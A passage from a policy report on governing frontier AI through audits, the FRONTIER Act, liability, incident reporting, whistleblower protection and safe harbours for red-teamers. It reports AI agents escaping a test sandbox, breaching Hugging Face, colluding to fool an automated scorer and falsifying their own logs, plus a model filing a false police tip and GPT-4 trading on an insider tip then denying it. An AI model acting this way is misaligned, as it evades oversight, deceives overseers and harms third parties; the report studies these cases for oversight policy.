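| Detect lies in a chatbot's replies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | The first hidden layer of access, with modest help from data and compute |

The first result makes statistical sense. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of another's, so the true gap is 15 percentage points. An auditor who sends 50 applications from each group and compares the approval rates gets an estimate with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 50), or about 10 points. With only two applications from each group, the standard error is about 49 points and the estimate is nearly useless. The auditor can reduce the error by sending more applications,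 without needing to look inside the model.

Queries help much less when the developer may be cheating, because the auditor can't trust the answers. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in the probes' training, more compute still helped, but more access did not always help.

A government could use these results when negotiating with a developer that refuses to open its model's hidden layers but might offer many more free queries instead. The extra queries would be a fair substitute in a discrimination audit but a poor one if the auditor suspects manipulation. The results are less informative about dangerous capabilities, which none of the three tasks measured. Two of the tasks used tiny models, and the researchers could train their probes on examples with known answers, which a real auditor often lacks. The study also left out documents and interviews,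 which most distinguish an audit from a test.

### Encouraging and accrediting audits

A government can get audits started fastest by asking companies for them. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have until 31 December to hire them, with standards for controlling AI and reviews by company boards to follow in January. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have hired auditors or evaluators within about three months of the pledge, and the first findings could plausibly arrive before the Geneva summit.

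However, a company can meet such a pledge with a weak auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance.

Accreditation would let only qualified organisations call themselves auditors. But an accreditor needs an agreed method to test applicants on, and such methods hardly exist for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, similarly reports that the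 systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Accreditation could start with better-understood areas, such as the security of model weights and whether a company follows its own procedures. For loss of control, accreditation today would have some value, mostly as evidence that an auditor is competent and honest, but the auditor's conclusions could still be wrong.

### Requiring audits: the FRONTIER Act

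Illinois's SB 315 already requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, as Charnock and colleagues note. The EU's code of practice commits signatories to using qualified outside evaluators for model tests. The most detailed plan is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a US bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026.

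The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it. The money thresholds apply to the combined total for the previous three years.

| Tier | Who falls into it | Main duty it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new frontier model |
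| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework. This check alone would reward a company for promising little, although the bill would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, including for models used only by the company's staff. The developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to systems and staff, and the verifier's report must describe any important limits on that access. If the verifier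 finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. This standard is permissive for very valuable models. If a verifier multiplied probabilities by amounts, a model worth $100 billion to the economy could pass with a 10% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, because the expected loss is $50 billion. The bill leaves it to verifiers to propose better methods when they apply for a licence.

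Supporters like that flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it doesn't write into law technical standards that would soon be out of date. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market in verifiers. But the verifiers' customers would be the developers, so competition would push verifiers to offer what developers want.

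The compute threshold is a more obvious flaw. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer does not count as a frontier model under the bill, however capable it is. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not respond if the compute needed to train frontier models kept falling. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

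The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on the day of its introduction, and had listed no further action by September. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as a proposal. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then. Even a law enacted on 1 January would come too late for the Geneva summit. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and that deadline, 30 June, falls eight days after the summit closes. The largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

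### Liability and insurance

Liability law could create demand for audits without a mandate. If courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause, developers will want insurance. Insurers will want to know how likely claims are, and they can offer lower premiums to developers with good audit results.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of facing a $2 billion claim. The expected cost is $20 million a year. If an audit leads to repairs that halve the chance, the expected cost falls by $10 million a year, and a developer whose premium fell by that much would be willing to pay $3 million for the audit. Officials would not have to choose the auditor or define the method, and the insurer would have its own money at stake if the auditor was careless.

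To win damages from an AI developer, a hospital that loses its network to hackers has to prove that a particular model helped the hackers and that the developer was at fault, which may be impossible. If developers expect to win such cases, they have little liability to insure.

Even when the law is clear, liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $20 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, and an insurer covering only the company's liability has no reason to demand more.

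Insurers may also refuse to cover AI harm. They have almost no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer that excludes AI harm from its policies doesn't need to know how safe the model is, so it has no reason to want audits. The developer is still liable for any damages, but nobody outside the company prices the risk.

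By January 2026, insurers had already asked regulators for permission to make such exclusions. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly. Either answer would help. If regulators refused, insurers would have to examine the risk they were carrying. If regulators agreed, developers would know they had no cover and might buy specialised AI policies, whose sellers would have good reason to ask for an audit. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require developers that sell to them to have explicit AI cover.

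Audits can create legal risks for both developers and auditors. A developer that learns of a flaw from an auditor and fails to fix it looks worse in court than one that never knew, and Charnock and colleagues list this risk among the reasons for companies to hesitate. Auditors may fear that victims will sue them for missing a danger. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all such claims. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues also favour legal protection, but only for auditors that follow established good practice. Their approach seems better, because under the bill a merely careless verifier could lose its licence but would not owe victims damages.

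### Who pays and who chooses

When a developer hires its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient to keep the contract, and the developer can replace it or shop around for a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that make shopping around harder, and observe a waiting period when moving to or from a job at a developer. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

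Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer remains the verifier's client. The bill bans payments that depend on the result of the yearly audit, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. A verifier has some reason to be strict, because it can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer ignored its advice. A regulator could go further by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself. The bill already requires large developers to pay a registration fee, so a system for collecting the money would exist.

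METR avoids the payment problem in another way. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, only free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. METR (2026) also criticised an Anthropic risk report in May, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic invited METR back three months later.

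One case is weak evidence, and developers still decide which evaluators get access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it, but Anthropic wrote these criteria and applies them itself. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid altogether in such a small field. For example, SaferAI scored a safety framework that it had helped the Emirati company G42 write.

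### Who decides what is published

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that outside experts responded that month with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, setting conditions for such work. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cutting material to protect confidential information.

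In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main benchmark gave a speedup of 1.9 times, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

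Because the range is so wide, readers need to see which evidence was decisive, but mostly they can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Many readers drew strong conclusions anyway. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had led many people to expect self-improving AI sooner than they had before.

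Redaction does not always do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's rights also did not prevent an awkward finding in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

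On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, replying in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing material could accelerate other developers. It accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne wrote back the same day, under the same title (Byrne, 2026), to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December.

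Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because if the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could worsen the danger METR was measuring. But that reason applies to publication, and Byrne was now asking to read the report in private. If Anthropic doubts that a committee of MPs can keep the contents secret, it could offer the report to AISI, whose staff already handle sensitive material about Anthropic's models and could tell the committee whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

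Cotra would want more than that. She argues that while the science of these risks is so young, nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and control the text, while the developer has a narrow right to remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Someone must still decide what is sensitive. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would redact a verifier's report first, and federal or participating state officials could challenge the redactions. A senior Commerce Department official would then have 30 days to decide, after reading the original if necessary. The department could also demand the unredacted report at any time, but the bill gives foreign parliaments no such right.

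## Incident reports, whistleblowers and protection for outside researchers

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some of the company's staff had known for more than six weeks that agents in its research environment were getting onto the internet without permission. A government could have learned this without a new evaluation or audit if OpenAI had been required to report what its staff had seen, or if staff had had a safe way to report it themselves. Outside researchers also find flaws in models, but some keep quiet because they fear a lawsuit or losing their accounts.

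### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had turned off their usual safeguards and put them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents given one looked for a way to cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited a flaw in the server that supplied their software packages and reached the internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they used leaked login credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into its servers and copy four private code repositories.

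Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring. It did not know whose agents were responsible when it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

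Hugging Face's report on the attack gave other organisations advice they could use at once. The company had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse and first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and advised others to have such a model ready before an attack. A hospital's security team could follow that advice, which a capability evaluation would have been unlikely to produce.

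OpenAI had missed several warnings. By 26 May, agents in training had used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this activity around the same time. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving messages for one another on the server, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

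### What METR's investigation added

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than trying to get the answers, the motive assumed in early accounts. For other developers, this means that restricting access to the answers would not stop agents trying to tamper with the scoring, but removing impossible tasks and no longer rewarding cheating might.

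METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsification was small in scale, but incident reports rely on such records, so investigators can no longer assume that an agent's log is accurate.

The investigation explained the agents' behaviour much better than it explained the company's. Its agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training, as well as OpenAI's own inquiry and planned remedies, so it could not establish why staff let the run continue on 27 June. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that, while drafting, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators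 to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, with a law to compel companies if necessary.

### Which events a developer must report

An incident can help other developers only if a law defines which events count as incidents and the developer reports it in time to a body that can understand the report. Someone then has to establish the cause, and the finding has to reach companies that could make the same mistake.

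The break-in exposed a weakness in the definitions. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

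Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably met the condition about evaluations, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and not deception. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, though METR's later finding about falsified records makes it easier to argue that they had. The hardest condition to meet was catastrophic risk, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

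Legislators deliberately set the Californian threshold this high. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists an amendment to SB 53 that limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, believes the earlier bill would have covered the break-in. OpenAI opposed that bill but has now asked California to toughen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

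No reporting duty in force in July 2026 clearly covered the break-in. The EU's duty may not reach the unreleased internal model that carried out most of the attack, as The Next Web notes. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, their bill requires reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would probably exempt the break-in.

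Arnold and Llerena suggest that the trigger should be information likely to change the government's or the public's view of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. This would be a better test than deception, which a company may be able to establish only after a long investigation. However, a compliance officer would need examples to apply a phrase as broad as "unexpected behaviour".

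### Deadlines, recipients and what happens next

Deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* sets out California's, and the EU's code of practice gives different deadlines for different kinds of harm.

| | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
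| New York (from January 2027) | 72 hours | The new state oversight office |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

A short deadline lets officials warn others during an attack, but the developer will know less when it reports. The EU's code deals with this by calling for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Arnold and Llerena recommend something similar for the US, where the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Companies would send a simple notice first and a thorough report once the emergency is over, and officials would have the power to investigate.

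Who receives an incident report matters as much as the deadline for filing it. California's emergency office knows about earthquakes and wildfires, but a report about agents exploiting a package server needs a reader with different expertise. The EU's AI Office is better suited to assess such a report. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the public in California can also report critical safety incidents, which could help when the victim notices an incident before the developer does.

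An investigation then has to find the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after the break-in, METR proposed having independent investigators establish the conditions of an incident, which safeguards were active, and whether agents deceived people or colluded. The investigators would also trace the behaviour to its origin in training, if possible, and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries to supply basic facts sooner. If an incident occurred in April 2027, ministers in Geneva that June might know what had happened but not why.

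Sharing is the weakest stage of incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that state officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. These rules guard against leaks, but they provide no direct way to share lessons with other developers. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act does let the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with other countries if they first sign confidentiality agreements.

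Developers sometimes report incidents voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-outs of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement, perhaps because it was less embarrassing once another company had gone first. But Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May, an incident nobody had disclosed.

### Near misses and the example of aviation

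A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose one in 50 escapes from a test environment leads to serious harm. A regulator who is told only about harmful escapes will miss an average of 49 others before learning of the first harmful one.

Aviation learned from a fatal crash in 1974 that safety warnings need to reach every airline. In October that year, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a landing clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

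In 1976 the US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other staff report problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, analyses the reports and sends out warnings. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

A similar system for AI might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. If the law had required OpenAI to report any case in which agents gained internet access that it had meant to deny them, with California's 15-day deadline, a report on the events of 26 May would have been due on 10 June, a month before the attack. If that report had warned Hugging Face that AI agents were hunting for leaked credentials, the company could have found and cancelled more of those credentials. A report on the alert of 27 June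 would have been due by 12 July, in the middle of the attack, or by 30 June under New York's 72-hour deadline. But OpenAI would have had to recognise what its staff were seeing, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

All these deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident or its model's part in it, so they don't address slow detection. In July 2026, during internal testing, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this only in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The tip did little harm because the police had marked it as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude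 AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other press reports. The incident would not meet the American laws' harm thresholds, but it was a clear near miss, since a more plausible tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Other developers might have wanted to consider the same precaution in July, had they known about the incident.

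The aviation model has limits. Pilots have a strong reason to report dangers that could kill them, but a developer's silence mostly endangers other people. Removing names protects a pilot because there are many thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier developers that a technical description may be enough to identify the company. Near misses are also fairly clearly defined in aviation, whereas AI agents may try to get out of their sandboxes so often that officials couldn't review a report of every attempt. A law could require prompt reports only when an agent gets access that its developer meant to deny, and periodic totals for failed attempts.

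Immunity is the hardest part to copy. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack without a clear legal duty to do so, and on 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit may make other developers more reluctant to disclose incidents. But it would be hard to defend giving a company full immunity for reporting that its agents had damaged a hospital. It seems reasonable to promise that regulators will not fine a company for a near miss it reports promptly, while still allowing victims to sue over actual harm.

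### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK government announced on 12 October 2026 that ministers would consider how to identify and report AI near misses through a bill already before Parliament (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs the same day that the government wanted to understand AI incidents properly so that "lessons are shared and future harm prevented". Officials were also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

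The bill updates the rules for organisations that provide essential services, along with digital services and data centres. Organisations must send the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre an initial notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They must also report significant security breaches that have not interrupted a service, which include some near misses. These duties fall on the organisation that suffers the incident, so if an AI agent entered a British hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not have to.

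The government therefore tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) would follow. The government also planned to share information internationally only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. It could then brief the hosts of the Geneva summit, but not the United Arab Emirates, which will host the next one.

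*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that the clause goes much further than incident reporting. On this reading, if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, order it to run tests and penalise it for refusing. Smith objects that the government introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for proper debate. The article also cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU.

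The figures on delays are weak evidence against this clause, because the 7% arose while the UK had no general AI law. The complaint about breadth is stronger. Much of what matters will be in the secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. Parliament did get further opportunities to discuss the bill itself, as the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. The government could partly address the complaint about breadth by stating in the act that ministers may use the powers only to investigate incidents and near misses, or to prevent a specific danger to an essential service.

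In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". She also called for companies to monitor agents while they run, citing an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal that took months to come to light. Her employer sells security products, but the fact that Anthropic took two months over the police tip supports her point. The new clause is unlikely to produce many reports before the Geneva summit because consultation and further rules have to come first.

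### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about a danger that the company has not recognised or does not want to report. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

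The three dispute the company's account and accuse it of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

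Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the two public accounts, and both could be partly true. A company needs rules to protect secrets such as model weights, but it can enforce reasonable rules in a way that frightens people with legitimate concerns. The dispute matters to governments whichever side is right. A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. That access is less useful if the employees evaluators meet are afraid to answer questions.

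Whistleblower laws make it illegal for an employer to punish staff for certain disclosures. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act does not appear to protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither a public authority nor a colleague. According to the committee's analysis, the legislature also removed contractors from the protected group, although developers often use them for red teaming. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, and the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the AI Act's rules.

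General whistleblower laws often protect people who report that their employer is breaking the law, but a dangerous decision about AI may be legal. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Contracts can also silence employees. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

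A government could close the main gaps in whistleblower protection by protecting contractors, covering disclosures about serious dangers that are not illegal, and naming AISI and accredited evaluators as permitted recipients. Opening a confidential line to AISI would take only weeks, but people who used it might still lose their jobs unless the law changed. Ministers also cannot control when people come forward, so the line might receive no reports before a summit, or one alarming report that officials have no time to check.

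### Safe harbours and rewards for outside researchers

A safe harbour is a legal promise that researchers who test a system in good faith will not face a lawsuit or lose their access for doing so. Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone break into a hospital's network. The test requires requests that the developer's terms of use forbid. The developer's automated systems may close the researcher's account, perhaps ending months of unrelated work. If the researcher publishes a working attack, the developer might also sue for breach of contract or under an anti-hacking law.

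The threat of a lawsuit can deter researchers even when no company sues. A doctoral student facing even a small chance of a long legal dispute may choose a safer subject or keep a finding private. Researchers also risk losing their accounts. In January 2024, Gary Marcus and Reid Southen reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that the image company Midjourney had banned Southen's account while they were testing whether its model reproduced scenes from copyrighted films.

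*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to outside researchers. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules on disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend the researchers' accounts for such work. The rules would typically require researchers to avoid harming users, take no more private data than they need, and give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for applicants, or judge disputed cases afterwards through a proper appeals process.

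A company's promise of safe harbour for researchers binds only that company. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but this policy does not stop a company from suing. The UK's Computer Misuse Act, passed in 1990, did not include a public-interest defence for security research. Such laws concern unauthorised access to computers, so it is often unclear how they apply to someone who only persuades a chatbot to give a forbidden answer. Legislation could provide a more dependable safe harbour but would take longer.

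Bug bounties reward researchers for reporting flaws, but the findings go to the company and not necessarily to anyone else. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent's safeguards against biological misuse, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is sensible until a dangerous flaw is fixed. A government could ask developers to send AISI a copy of each serious finding and to let researchers publish an outline after the fix.

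Developers can change their terms of use in days, so a safe harbour is one of the few measures a government could request in the spring of 2027 and expect to work by June. Some findings might arrive quickly because researchers already have results they are withholding. Most would concern weaknesses in the public product's safeguards.

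## Public funding for testers, research and evidence reviews

A government can pay people to investigate the risks it worries about most, whereas unpaid outside researchers choose the problems that interest them. It doesn't need a developer's permission to spend the money, and a minister with an existing budget can often start without a new law. How soon the first results arrive depends on whether the money funds testers, research or evidence reviews.

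| What the money buys | UK example | Time to first results |
|---|---|---|
| A state testing body, helped by existing testers | The £100 million taskforce of 2023 | About 18 weeks after its chair started |
| A review of the evidence | The International AI Safety Report | Just over 6 months for an interim edition, about 14 for a full one |
| Bounties for new tests | AISI's programme of November 2024 | Probably a few months |
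| Research grants | The Alignment Project of 2025 | Probably a year or more |
| A private testing industry | An £11 million innovation fund | Probably several years |

### The taskforce before Bletchley

The UK government first intended its £100 million mostly for infrastructure for foundation models and for buying AI for public services. Its press release of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, said that a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the taskforce that had obtained Covid vaccines, would make these investments. The release mentioned safety largely as a way to win enough public trust for people to adopt the technology.

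In June, the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair and linked the taskforce's work to the coming summit. In September, it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers had announced the money before they announced the summit, which probably saved months because they only had to repurpose that money.

When Hogarth arrived, the science department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to join. By the Frontier AI Taskforce's (2023) own count, its researchers' combined experience in the field rose from 3 years to 50 in the first 11 weeks, and to 150 by week 18. The total reflects the taskforce's ability to recruit, not what the recruits found. Some recruits kept other jobs, including the research director, Yarin Gal, who remained a professor at Oxford.

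Hiring alone would have been too slow, so the taskforce also brought in organisations that already had staff and methods. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. The security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to design tests for social harms. By 30 October the taskforce had 11 partners. It operated under the Treasury's normal spending controls, so other governments could probably move as fast without special exemptions.

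Public funding was less help in getting access to models and computers. In June, developers had promised early access to their models, but the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), published two days before the summit, described the taskforce as still working with them to secure it. The taskforce supported a new supercomputer at the University of Bristol, Isambard-AI, but it did not launch until July 2025.

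On the summit's first day, the taskforce planned to give 10-minute demonstrations of misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The BBC reported that in one demonstration at the summit, Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a trader for an invented company. The model received an inside tip about a merger, traded on it and then denied having done so. The researchers didn't need early access for this because GPT-4 was already on sale.

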